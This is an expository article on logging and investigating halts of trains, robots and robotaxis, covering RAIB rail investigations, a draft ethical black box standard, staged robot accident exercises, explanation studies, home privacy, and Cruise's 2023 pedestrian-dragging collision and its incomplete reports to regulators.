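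Railway staff can also report concerns in confidence, through CIRAS in Britain and C3RS in the United States. NASA receives the C3RS reports, as well as confidential reports from American pilots. Railway staff's reports can cover habits that recorder data doesn't explain, such as drivers resetting a faulty train without knowing why it stopped.

### A restart that lost seven speed restrictions

The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no signals beside the track. A computer at the control centre in Machynlleth radios each train the distance it may travel and its maximum speed, and a screen in the cab shows the driver both. In October 2017, the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all to give people at level crossings enough warning of an approaching train.

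RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) reconstructs how the data disappeared. Just after 23:00 on 19 October, a train requested a stretch of track that it had already released and the signalling computer had since given to another train. The computer restarted itself, as its designers intended for such a conflict. Three trains had to wait, and at about 23:19 the signallers allowed normal running again. Nobody had reason to think the restart unusual, because the computer restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year.

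The restart erased the seven restrictions because the computer held them in volatile memory. A second system should have reloaded them from its own copy but did not. Before releasing the trains, signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list. The software component that reloaded the restrictions also updated the screen. When it failed, the screen kept showing the old data, with green flags marking all seven restrictions as active, so even a careful signaller would have found nothing wrong.

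The designers had relied on that check. European requirements called for safety integrity level 4, the highest, for controlling train speeds, but the reloading system met only level 2. A human check can make up such a difference if it is independent of the system. Suppose, with invented figures, that reloading fails once in 1,000 restarts and that signallers miss one failure in 100. A failure would then go unnoticed once in 100,000 restarts. If a single fault defeats both the reloading and the check, the rate stays at one in 1,000.

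Four trains used the line the next morning without the speed restrictions. The first three drivers reported nothing. Shortly after 10:00, the fourth train ran at about 80 kilometres per hour through a section restricted to 30, and its driver reported a fault with the display. No accident resulted.

The repair then destroyed much of the evidence. A technician restarted the equipment several times and, at 11:51, asked the supplier for help. After trying other options, the supplier's engineer advised deleting the database of restrictions, and staff re-entered them by hand. Normal service resumed at 15:50. By then the database was gone. Nobody had saved the event log that could have confirmed the failure, and new entries overwrote it. The technician and the engineer had saved a different log because it had been useful before. Neither the supplier nor Network Rail, which owns the line, had told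 them what else to keep.

As a result, RAIB could identify a corrupted database only as the "probable" cause. Few of the original design records could be found, so Hitachi, which had taken over the supplier, had to build a replica in France and work backwards from the software. Stopping one software component in the replica reproduced the failure. RAIB found no better explanation, but it could not rule out electrical interference, a power fault or a timing error.

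According to the surviving log, all the restrictions had loaded correctly after the previous restart, on 27 September, so any corruption must have occurred in the next 22 days. Investigators could establish this only because the system had logged a restart at which nothing went wrong.

A robot's halt log should therefore include every restart, even the uneventful ones, and list which safety settings were active before and after each. The list has to come from the part of the machine that enforces the settings, since a display may be out of date. A delivery robot that lost a no-go area during a restart would seem to work normally until it drove into that area. Technicians also need a way, preferably a quick one, to copy the data before they begin repairs, because they will be under pressure to get the machine moving.

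British railways also had a standard form for reporting signalling failures, introduced in 2008. Its template for this newer kind of signalling was left blank because the industry had too little experience to define failure categories, and it was still blank when RAIB investigated. Network Rail said it was tracking the Cambrian defects locally in more detail, but RAIB found no formal process for analysing the standard reports and using the lessons when buying new systems. Anyone designing a form for robot halts will also have too little experience to define the categories well, so an "other" category with room for a description may be more useful at first than a precise list.

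After the incident, every restart required staff to enter the restrictions by hand and send a test train to check them. They later replaced this with a second restart and an independent check against the data log. RAIB recommended a procedure for saving data after failures on the line, and ORR (2021) recorded that recommendation as implemented. RAIB also recommended a technical solution so that safety would no longer depend on such procedures. According to a letter by Stewart (2024), ORR closed that recommendation in March 2024, more than six years after the restart.

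### An hour outside Lewisham

On the evening of 2 March 2018, a train struggled to leave Lewisham station in south-east London because of ice on the electrified third rail. The train behind it, which was crowded and had no toilets, stopped at a signal at 17:37, about 10 metres from the platform. It stood across a junction and blocked other trains, and within 18 minutes ten trains were at a standstill.

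After 63 minutes, a passenger opened a door with the emergency handle and climbed down to the track. The third rail was live, and another train had passed that door two minutes earlier. More than 30 people eventually left the train on their own initiative, and passengers also got out of several other trains. Staff could not restore the power with people on the track, so most of the trains were stuck for about four and a half hours. Nobody was seriously hurt.

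The information needed to act sooner was available. According to RAIB's *Self-detrainment of passengers onto lines that were still open to traffic* (2019), the signal box manager mentioned the problem to control centre staff from the train company, Southeastern, 9, 18 and 33 minutes after the second train stopped. The Network Rail controller responsible for such incidents sat at the same group of desks but heard about it only after 38 minutes. A manager equipped to clear the ice was in an office next to the station.

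The computer display did not help either. It used colours to show how late each train was, and the last colour, pink, covered every delay of more than 20 minutes. The train that could not pull away had left central London 67 minutes late because of the weather, so it was already pink before it reached the ice. Showing how long each train had been stationary would have distinguished stuck trains from late ones that were still moving.

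Network Rail defined a stationary train as stranded if staff did not expect it to continue within a reasonable time (as a guide, 10 to 15 minutes), or if they expected it to continue only after an unacceptable wait (as a guide, 30 minutes). But nobody declared either train stranded, so nobody drew up the contingency plan that a declaration would have required.

RAIB found that the procedures left room for judgement and did not make clear who should recognise a stranded train. The signallers kept believing that the train in front was about to clear the line, because its driver reported slow progress and it had only a short distance to go. The definition is weak because it depends on what staff expect, so each encouraging report can postpone the decision. A timer that starts when the train stops would not depend on those expectations. Companies that run robots could use such a timer to alert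 a named person after a fixed period, even if the machine seems likely to recover.

The signallers could have used an emergency rule to bring the second train past the red signal and into the platform once there was room. The signal box manager had the authority to approve this himself. He was discussing it with the control centre at 18:40, and the alarm about the passenger on the track interrupted the call a minute later.

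How long passengers will wait is hard to predict. RAIB's *North Pole Junction* (2019) describes how people began leaving another stranded train in London in July 2019 after 57 minutes, in hot weather and with the power still on. The two figures are close, but investigators looked at these trains because people got out, so the figures don't show how long passengers usually wait. The night before the Lewisham incident, passengers on two trains near New Milton in Hampshire were stuck until the morning, and RAIB knew of no reports that any had left unsafely. Crowding, heat, toilets and the sight of a nearby platform probably matter as much as the length of the wait, so a useful record would include the conditions on board.

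RAIB could reconstruct the evening almost to the second by combining the signalling log, station cameras, the train's computer and the electrical control room's log. A recorder on the second train could have shown how long it stood there but not why, because the cause was ice under a different train. Likewise, a recorder on a robotaxi stuck behind another one would not show why the one ahead had stopped.

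RAIB recommended clearer instructions on when to declare a train stranded, and ORR (2020) recorded this as implemented. That status deserves some caution. After passengers left a stranded train near Kentish Town in 2011, RAIB recommended that companies learn to recognise when a small problem could become a major one. ORR considered that recommendation implemented in 2013, although its inspections then found deficiencies in how Network Rail dealt with stranded trains. In its Lewisham report, RAIB wrote that implementing the earlier recommendation more fully might have made four of its five new ones unnecessary. The companies themselves made a more concrete change. Southeastern's drivers now have to make an "ice call" within two minutes of first having trouble drawing power, which leaves much less to their judgement.

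### One power disturbance across a fleet

At about 16:52 on 9 August 2019, several electricity generators disconnected from the British grid, probably after a lightning strike. The supply frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell below 49 for about 33 seconds, with a low of 48.8. Most trains kept running, but Siemens had programmed two related types, Class 700 and Class 717, to disconnect their motors below 49 hertz, and these trains shut down within a fifth of a second.

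The power supply was back to normal within minutes, but many of the trains would not restart. ORR's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) traces this to a software update that had been installed on only some of the trains. Drivers could clear the shutdown on trains with the older version by resetting the battery, but a technician had to come with a laptop for those with the newer version.

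Siemens had made the change for safety. A driver often cannot tell what shut a train down, and if the cause is damaged equipment, restoring the power could start a fire or electrocute someone. The newer software therefore allowed only a technician to perform certain resets, after finding out what had happened. It mistakenly applied this rule to shutdowns caused by low supply frequency. The low-frequency shutdown seems to have been meant to prevent electrical interference with the signals, a risk that ends when the frequency recovers. Siemens accepted that a temporary drop should not have required a technician.

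A manual reset is a sensible precaution for one damaged train, but it works badly when dozens of machines need one at once. The operator, Govia Thameslink Railway, initially sent out 18 technicians, some to places that were hard to reach. Across the network, companies cancelled 371 trains completely and 220 in part. According to ORR, most faults that trigger a permanent lock-out arise on a single train, so they are unlikely to affect many at once. But all the trains share the power supply, and those with the same software respond to it in the same way. Many therefore locked out together, as their software specified, although nobody had explicitly intended that outcome.

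The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco during the blackout of December 2025 had a similar common cause, and those that stalled in Wuhan may have had one too. If companies report such halts one vehicle at a time, an authority may see dozens of minor faults and miss the event that links them. To find the link, the authority needs the exact time of each halt, the software version and the state of whatever the vehicles share, such as the power supply, the network or a remote service.

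Even the number of trains remains unclear. In most of its report, ORR gives 29 trains that locked out, of which drivers restarted 7 and technicians 22, but its conclusion refers to 30 trains that needed a technician. Resilience First (2019) quotes a government report that 60 trains shut down and drivers restarted around half. Bialek (2019), in a presentation at Cambridge, also gives 60 and adds that the drivers who restarted their trains needed no more than 10 minutes. ORR may have left out trains that restarted quickly, which could explain its lower total but not the discrepancy within its own report. A shared list of when each train stopped, when it restarted and who reset it would probably have resolved these differences.

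## A flight recorder for robots, and explanations of why a robot stopped

Aircraft and many trains must carry recorders, but a care robot that stops in someone's kitchen may leave no record that anyone outside the manufacturer can read. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal status. They call it an ethical black box because they think putting a robot among people without one would be irresponsible.

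They argue that without such data nobody can reliably find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so nobody can hold the right people responsible. They also expect the public to distrust robots that have no recorder. *On robots with reasoning capabilities and human-like appearance and behaviour* (Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey about driverless cars that gives this some support. In the survey, 73% of respondents expected a ban on driving software that could not recall a collision. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield wrote that the law should require a standard recorder in all robots and in some other AI systems.

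Robots probably need flight recorders most outside factories. Most industrial robots work behind fences, and their operators have training. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robot Accident Investigation* that care robots and robot toys share rooms with children and frail people who have no training. If such a robot fails, the family depends on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer may not have kept any data.

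### What the recorder stores

The recorder collects data from the robot's sensors, its actuators (motors and other parts that move it) and the software that decides what to do. For Pepper, a humanoid robot with 25 sensors and 20 motors, Winfield and colleagues would record camera images, sound, touches, joint positions, battery level, internet connection and the robot's position in the room. They would also record the robot's own speech and, for spoken commands, both the audio and the speech recogniser's transcript. An investigator could then tell whether the robot misheard "stop" or heard it correctly and carried on.

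In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into draft 0.1 of an open standard for social robots, which are robots designed to interact with people. The draft covers only the data and their format, and Winfield (2022) acknowledges in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* that it is incomplete.

Under the draft, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect how the robot works. Winfield and colleagues also have in mind a robot that answers the question "Why did you just do that?", but it would have to read its own recorder, which they admit in a footnote would break the rule. Giving the explaining software a copy of the log would probably solve the problem.

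The recorder holds a single meta data record (MD), which identifies the robot, its manufacturer, a responsible person and the recorder. A second record, called "data data" (DD), gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest. Everything else goes into robot data records (RD). When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data records.

Every record includes its size, date and time, and ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents and used to detect accidental damage. The other fields have four-letter labels. actD holds the position the software demanded of a motor, and actV the position the motor reached. If the two differ, investigators can look for a blocked wheel or a broken motor. If the software never demanded any movement, they can turn to decC, which holds the robot's decisions as code numbers, each with an optional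 reason. txtC holds commands to the robot, and txtR holds its replies.

The draft suggests recording motor positions and short-range sensor values every two seconds, a camera image every ten seconds, and commands and replies whenever they occur.

### One halt in the draft format

In this invented example, a care robot stops while crossing a kitchen. The table leaves out the date, the robot's own clock time, the record size, the checksum and the data for one of the two wheels.

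| Recorder time | Fields | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05:10:000 | `actD 001:+0150.00` `actV 001:+0148.50` `irSe 03:045` | The wheel is following its commands, and infrared sensor 3 has a low reading |
| 14:05:12:000 | `actD 001:+0170.00` `actV 001:+0168.50` `irSe 03:210` | The wheel is still turning, and the sensor reading has risen |
| 14:05:12:400 | `decC 0007:obstacle ahead` | The software decides to stop and gives a reason |
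| 14:05:14:000 | `actD 001:+0175.00` `actV 001:+0175.00` `irSe 03:230` | The wheel has reached its last demanded angle |
| 14:05:15:000 | `camF 01:00307200:` (image) | Camera 1 takes a picture |
| 14:05:16:000 | `actD 001:+0175.00` `actV 001:+0175.00` `irSe 03:230` | The angle has not changed, so the robot is standing still |
| 14:09:41:200 | `txtC Run` | Somebody tells the robot to continue |
| 14:09:42:000 | `actD 001:+0180.00` `actV 001:+0177.50` `irSe 03:040` | The wheel is turning again, and the sensor reading is low |

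An investigator could learn from these records that the robot stopped within about two seconds of its decision, stood for roughly four and a half minutes and moved again only after a command. By then the obstacle had apparently gone. The picture might show whether the obstacle was a chair or a person, but the camera took it 2.6 seconds after the decision, and a person could have stepped aside in that time.

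The records also don't show whether the motors still had power while the robot was stopped, or whether the command to continue came from the resident, a care worker or a technician in another city.

The draft's sample log also contains a halt and a timestamp error. A user's "Halt" command has the time 08:40:27.1. The later "Run" command has the same time, although it appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is presumably a copying mistake, but taken literally it means that the halt lasted no time. A checksum would not catch such an error, because an intact record can still contain a wrong time.

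### What a halt log needs in addition

Manufacturers could record most of the missing information in sysX, a field the draft lets them define as they like. But if each manufacturer defined it differently, nobody could compare their robots, and making such comparisons possible was one reason for having a standard. Fixed fields such as the following would be more useful.

| Missing field | Example entry | What it would help to establish |
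|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Protective stop, front bumper | Who or what stopped the robot |
| Stop category | 2 | Whether the motors kept their power |
| Software and model versions | Navigation 4.2.1, vision model 17 | Whether other robots with the same versions also stopped |
| Active safety settings | Speed limit 0.5 m/s, no-go area at stairs on | Whether an update or restart changed them |
| State of shared services | Home network lost at 14:04:50 | Whether several robots stopped for the same reason |
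| Remote commands | 14:07:30, operator 12, reverse 0.3 m, refused | What a remote operator tried, and whether the robot obeyed |
| Restart authorisation | Care worker, button on robot, floor checked | Who restarted the robot, and after what check |

The draft does have an optional field for the robot's version number, but it belongs to the single meta data record. Suppose a robot halts on Monday and receives new software on Tuesday. If the manufacturer updates the record, an investigator who reads the log on Wednesday will attribute Monday's halt to Tuesday's software. Every halt record should therefore include the version number.

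The first record should leave out the cause, as in European aviation reports. A bumper can trigger a stop because a child ran into the robot or because the switch is faulty, and the robot may be unable to tell which.

Two seconds between records is also too long. The humanoid in the Siemens work cell took only 0.5 to 1.3 seconds to come to rest, so it could begin and finish stopping between two records. A recorder could instead hold frequent measurements in temporary memory and save the last few seconds whenever the robot halts.

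The draft requires only two of the fields specific to robot data records, the robot's clock time and the checksum, so a manufacturer could comply without recording movements or decisions. The checksum offers little protection against fraud because the draft specifies a non-cryptographic one, which anyone who alters a record can recalculate to match. To settle a dispute between a manufacturer and an injured customer, a log needs a digital signature that the manufacturer cannot forge.

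### How much storage it takes

Pictures and sound take up almost all the storage. The estimate below assumes the robot records around the clock. It allows 1,000 characters for each two-second record, enough for the demanded and actual positions of Pepper's 20 motors (640 characters) and its other readings. Each picture is 307,200 bytes, the size in the draft's sample log, and one microphone records 16,000 two-byte samples per second.

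| Data | Calculation per day | Size per day | As stored under the draft | Time to fill 64 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motors, sensors, decisions | 43,200 × 1,000 bytes | 0.04 GB | 0.04 GB | About 4 years |
| One camera | 8,640 × 307,200 bytes | 2.7 GB | 5.3 GB | 12 days |
| One microphone | 86,400 × 32,000 bytes | 2.8 GB | 5.5 GB | 12 days |
| Everything | | 5.5 GB | 10.9 GB | 6 days |

Pictures and sound double in size because the recorder in the draft writes them as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte. Compression would reduce all these figures. Even without it, six days is far longer than the 25 hours a flight recorder keeps. Saving the motor and sensor data 100 times a second for ten seconds before and after each halt would add only about 2 megabytes per halt.

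A German team built a similar recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around a hospital. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype made from a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a memory card. The team plans to copy the data to a central server whenever a robot returns to its charging station. The design includes a separate power supply so that the recorder can keep running if the robot's power fails.

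To save space, their software can skip measurements that have hardly changed. This is sensible for a moving robot but risky for a halted one, whose wheels and joints may not move for minutes. The log would then have a gap during the halt, and a reader could not tell whether the robot was stationary or the recorder was broken. A short record at regular intervals, confirming that the robot is on and the recorder is working, would let the reader tell the difference.

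### Staged accidents

Winfield, Jirotka and others tested the recorder in RoboTIPS, a research project in Bristol and Oxford that staged robot accidents and had volunteers investigate them. In the first scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman called Rose on the floor of her flat while her care robot, which should have called for help, moves around aimlessly.

Winfield and colleagues had first worked through this case on paper, using a method called why-because analysis. For each pair of events, the investigator asks whether the second would have happened without the first. In their version, Rose fell while reaching for a high cupboard, and the robot played no part in the fall. It failed to raise the alarm because its connection to the home's central hub kept dropping out and because repeated cleaning with disinfectant had damaged its sensors. According to the imaginary log, it had asked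 aloud several times for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the requests. The researchers recommended that the robot alert a maintenance engineer instead. The case illustrates the method well, but it cannot show that a recorder works, because the researchers invented both the evidence and the explanation.

Human witnesses may be poor at noticing what a robot does. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Dumitru and colleagues interviewed 22 people online who had played the neighbour in a version of Rose's story told with drawings. When asked immediately after the story what they had seen, several did not mention that the robot had spoken to them or moved closer, even when the interviewer prompted them. Drawings on a screen are less memorable than a robot in the room, and people at home may not have been paying full attention, but real witnesses usually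 wait much longer to be interviewed.

In April 2022, the team rehearsed the Rose case with a real Pepper robot and five colleagues as actors. Except for the one playing the victim, who knew the whole story, the actors knew only their own parts. Two investigators, who knew nothing about the accident in advance, inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the log. According to RoboTIPS (2025), they correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, as did a second pair who investigated the full version in July. A year later, investigators used witness statements and a log to trace a robot dog's strange behaviour to a software virus. For ethical reasons, nobody acted out the distress of the girl in that story, so the investigators had no accident scene to examine.

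The most detailed account is *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* by Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024). The exoskeleton is a wearable robot that helps people bend and straighten their arms. Its recorder saved 12 values per second: muscle signals from the upper arms, the resulting decisions to move, and the position, torque and temperature of both elbows.

In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes onto shelves. He gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, and Paul denies it. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box falls on his face, and a second supervisor finds him unconscious. Paul later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager thinks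 Paul was too upset to control it properly.

Student volunteers acted this out in February 2024. Two investigators who did not know the story then interviewed the characters, including a paramedic and a manufacturer's representative, and read the log.

The witnesses established that there had been a scuffle but disagreed about the push. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which supported Paul's account. But an unplanned fault kept the muscle signals out of the recording that day, so the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion. For the second accident, the witnesses explained why Paul was working alone, and the log showed every value dropping to zero when he fell. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, which fitted Paul's account better than the manager's.

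The log could not show why the power failed. The project's staff had disconnected it, but a flat battery, a loose cable or a fault in the recorder might have produced the same zeros. Because the recorder itself could fail, the investigators, too, asked for a regular confirmation record, or "heartbeat". For safety, the staff had cut the power while Paul was not moving a box, so the published finding that it failed during a lift matches the story but not what happened in the room. The recorder saved the elbow positions every second, so a closer reading might have revealed the difference.

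The investigators also found the data hard to interpret and wished they had had an exoskeleton expert on the team. In hindsight, they would have read the log before the interviews to ask more precise questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened.

These exercises show that people can use such a log in an investigation, but not how much it helps, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The organisers had also planted a cause that the recorder could detect, and each investigation lasted a day at most, whereas real ones take weeks or months. The lead investigator in the exoskeleton case, Carl Macrae, was not independent, because he had helped write the project's framework for investigations. A stronger test would give several outside teams the same set of accidents, half the teams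 with the log and half without, and include some accidents whose cause the recorder misses.

### Levels of transparency

A better way to view the data, which the investigators wanted, is already part of IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the IEEE later adopted it. The draft defines up to five levels of transparency for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The levels for two of these groups, as they apply to robots, are summarized below.

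| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device records the situation around the robot and can play it back |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log holds sensor data, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | The robot can answer "Why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
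| 4 | The robot can answer "What would you do if…?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also provide tools for visualising the log |

For investigators, each level includes those below it. For users, a robot may reach level 3 without an interactive manual.

A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with a good manual and no recorder would comply. A buyer should therefore ask which level the robot reaches for each group. For someone dealing with a halt, the important levels are probably level 3 for users, who need to know why the robot has stopped, and level 4 for investigators.

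Level 4 is easier to reach with some kinds of software than others. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and picks the action that violates them least. Such a program could log the principle that decided its action. A neural network that turns camera images directly into movements has no comparable rule to log. Its manufacturer could add a second program that writes reasons, but these would be interpretations of the decision, and an investigator would need to know that.

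The standard's drafting group debated whether a plain log is enough or whether people need an explanation. An explanation is easier to understand, but the system that generates it may introduce errors or bias.

### Do explanations help people restart a robot?

When a robot stops in a home or warehouse, the first person on the scene is rarely an engineer. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested what such a person needs to know. They simulated a robot that was supposed to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter but halted because of an error. Participants with no robotics expertise had to identify the cause and choose a remedy.

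One group received no explanation, which according to Das and colleagues was the normal situation with robots in use. The second learned only which action had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. The third was also told that the action had failed because the object was hidden from view. The fourth was told the failed action and the last successful one, which was scanning the objects around the robot. The fifth received all of this information.

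The full explanation worked best for finding both the cause and the remedy. A person told only "could not find the object" has to guess whether to move the object, turn on a light or restart the robot. If they also know that the robot has finished scanning and the object is hidden, they can move whatever is in the way.

Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write such explanations from the robot's internal state. In a second study, set in an office that was not in the network's training data, its explanations helped people as much as the handwritten ones. The experiments covered only failures that an ordinary person could understand and fix, so they provide little evidence about faults such as a broken motor controller, where the most useful message may be to leave the robot alone and call a technician.

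Robots also fail repeatedly in the same way, and a long explanation may become tiresome by the fourth time. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues therefore studied repeated failures in *User Study Exploring the Role of Explanation of Failures by Robots* (2023). People worked with a robot to fill a shelf and resolved its failures by handing it objects or taking objects from it. *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) compares ways of adapting explanations over four rounds. Since an explanation can influence how someone restarts a robot, a halt log should include the exact words the person received. The draft standard already has a suitable field, txtR.

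### The actual cause or a plausible one

Language models can now turn a log into fluent prose, and vision-language models can also use the camera images. Salvini and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that combines its sensor data with stored knowledge and reports that it slowed down to avoid a pedestrian who had stepped onto the crossing. They warn that an explanation produced after the event may not reflect how the robot actually made the decision. For example, the robot may have slowed down because its battery was low, and the pedestrian happened to appear at the same moment.

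This problem is worse when failures with different causes look similar. As with the robot that missed the cup, nobody can tell why a grasp failed from the outcome alone. Das and colleagues point out that a hidden object and an error in the vision software can look alike. An explanation based on how people interpret the scene may sound sensible, but it is not a reliable way to distinguish the two.

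A high success rate can hide this weakness. Suppose, with invented figures, that hidden objects cause 80 of 100 failed grasps and software errors cause the other 20. A program that always gives a hidden object as the cause is right 80% of the time but never detects a software error. An investigator most needs to know about those 20 failures, because the same error may affect every robot of that type.

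In the first user study by Das and colleagues, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and knew the cause of each simulated failure, so the study shows the value of a correct explanation. Their user studies do not establish how often a program's explanations are correct. Measuring that requires testing the program on failures with a known cause.

One way to test this is to produce several failures that look the same from outside but have different causes, and check whether the explanation changes with the cause. Another is to delete the decisive entry from the log. A trustworthy program should report that it cannot determine the cause. If it gives the same confident answer as before, it was probably relying on what usually happens and not on the evidence. A third test is to act on the explanation. If the explanation is that a box was hiding the cup, the robot should succeed once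 someone removes the box and changes nothing else. This test uses the same counterfactual reasoning as why-because analysis and can be repeated many times in a simulator.

Until a program has passed such tests, its explanation is best treated as a hypothesis. Supporting log entries would make it more credible, so the program should cite the entries it used, and the original log should remain available. A plausible guess may be enough for a resident who only wants the robot to move out of the doorway, provided that acting on the guess is harmless, but an investigator needs stronger evidence.

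Courts face the same difficulty. A robot cannot testify, but Salvini and colleagues think a court might accept its spoken account as another way of presenting its stored data. They fear judges will trust it too readily. In Britain, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. Challenging that presumption takes an expert, and a poor defendant may be unable to afford one. The person who knows the system best may work for the manufacturer being sued.

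Human accounts of robots have their own distortions. Accident investigators told the researchers that people describe social robots as they would a person or an animal, calling them shy, for instance. Flight crews aren't expected to describe an autopilot this way. If a witness says the robot "did not want" to let her past, the investigator should ask what the robot did. Her remark is still useful, because it may explain why she walked around the robot or tried to push it aside.

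### Recording in the home

A recorder that makes a halt easier to explain also collects evidence about the people in the room. In the Rose case, the imaginary log covered 24 hours and included where Rose and anyone else in the flat were. A real log could reveal when a resident sleeps, who visits and what she says on the phone. It would also record people such as a neighbour or cleaner, who did not choose to live with a robot.

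Once such data exist, other people will want them. Salvini and colleagues recall that Amazon refused in 2017 to give police the data from a murder suspect's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. They also discuss a proposal for home assistants that would report signs of alcoholism, depression or violence. Someone who fears that a care robot will report them may switch it off, leaving it unable to call for help if they fall.

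The draft standard does little to meet this objection. It describes the recorder as secure but has no rules on encryption, who may read the data or when to delete them, except that the oldest data are overwritten. Without pictures and sound, the recorder could take years to fill, so the most harmless data would be kept the longest. Even these data would show when someone was at home.

Most halts can probably be explained with much less data. Motor positions, decisions, network status and software versions would be enough to recognise a lost connection or a blocked wheel. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes whose recorder reaches level 3 for investigators without storing any personal data. If pictures or sound are needed, the robot could hold them for about a minute and save them only if it halts or bumps into something. The saved clip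 could stay encrypted on the robot until the resident or an investigating authority releases it.

Under this compromise, a recorder would have kept no pictures of the fall in the Rose case, because the care robot did not halt. It kept wandering about while Rose lay on the floor. A button that let a neighbour or paramedic save the last few minutes of footage would help in some cases, but only if they arrived before the recorder had overwritten the fall. A longer memory would solve this but increase surveillance. The resident should have a say in its length, since she has to live with the recorder.

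## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023, and the US federal crash reporting order

Even a good recording is of little use to a regulator if the company omits the most serious part of the event from its report. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. The car's cameras had filmed the event, and by the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew the car had dragged her. Cruise nevertheless left the dragging out of its first two reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

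Cruise (2024) later published two reviews it had commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the collision from the car's data. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, working for both Cruise and General Motors, examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former staff and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise redacted large parts of Exponent's analysis, including much of the section on how the car is designed to respond to a collision. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out the heavy redactions and Exponent's reputation for working with defendants.

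### The collision

Shortly before 9:30 pm, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light on southbound Cyril Magnin Street at Market Street. When the light turned green, both drove across Market Street. A woman was walking across the street ahead of them, against the pedestrian signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi. The Nissan's driver then fled.

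Exponent's times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer to the right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
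| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 5.8 | It detects that one wheel is out of step with the others and begins an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting the pedestrian. It would have had to start braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, and human drivers usually need longer than that to react. However, the software was tracking both her and the Nissan and had not allowed for the Nissan hitting her. Braking sooner could have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

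### Why the car moved again

The second movement would have been much easier to avoid. It was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Cruise had designed its cars to make an emergency stop after some collisions and, after less severe ones, to pull over out of moving traffic if possible. Pulling over makes sense after another car scrapes a robotaxi's side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit again, but it is the wrong response when somebody is under the car.

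Two errors led the car to try to pull over after the impact. Just before the impact, its laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car instead of in front of it and classified the impact as a side collision, which triggered the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software looked for a stopping place further on. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

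The car drove on because its software was wrong about where the impact had occurred, not because it failed to recognise the woman as a person. The software had lost track of what she was, but after a collision it treated any object that was not a vehicle the same way as a pedestrian. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

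The car finally stopped because her body was resisting its movement, and the resulting mismatch between the wheels triggered a fault response. This stop did not come from detecting her either. According to people who attended an internal meeting, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because the software could have searched for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a whole block. Cruise told California officials that a remote assistant was connected during the second movement but that the car had made the decision itself.

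A halt log with one record every two seconds, as in the draft standard for robot recorders, would probably miss the first stop. A log that gave the cause as "side collision" would correctly report the software's classification, but that classification was wrong. Investigators needed the camera images and the wheel data to discover the error.

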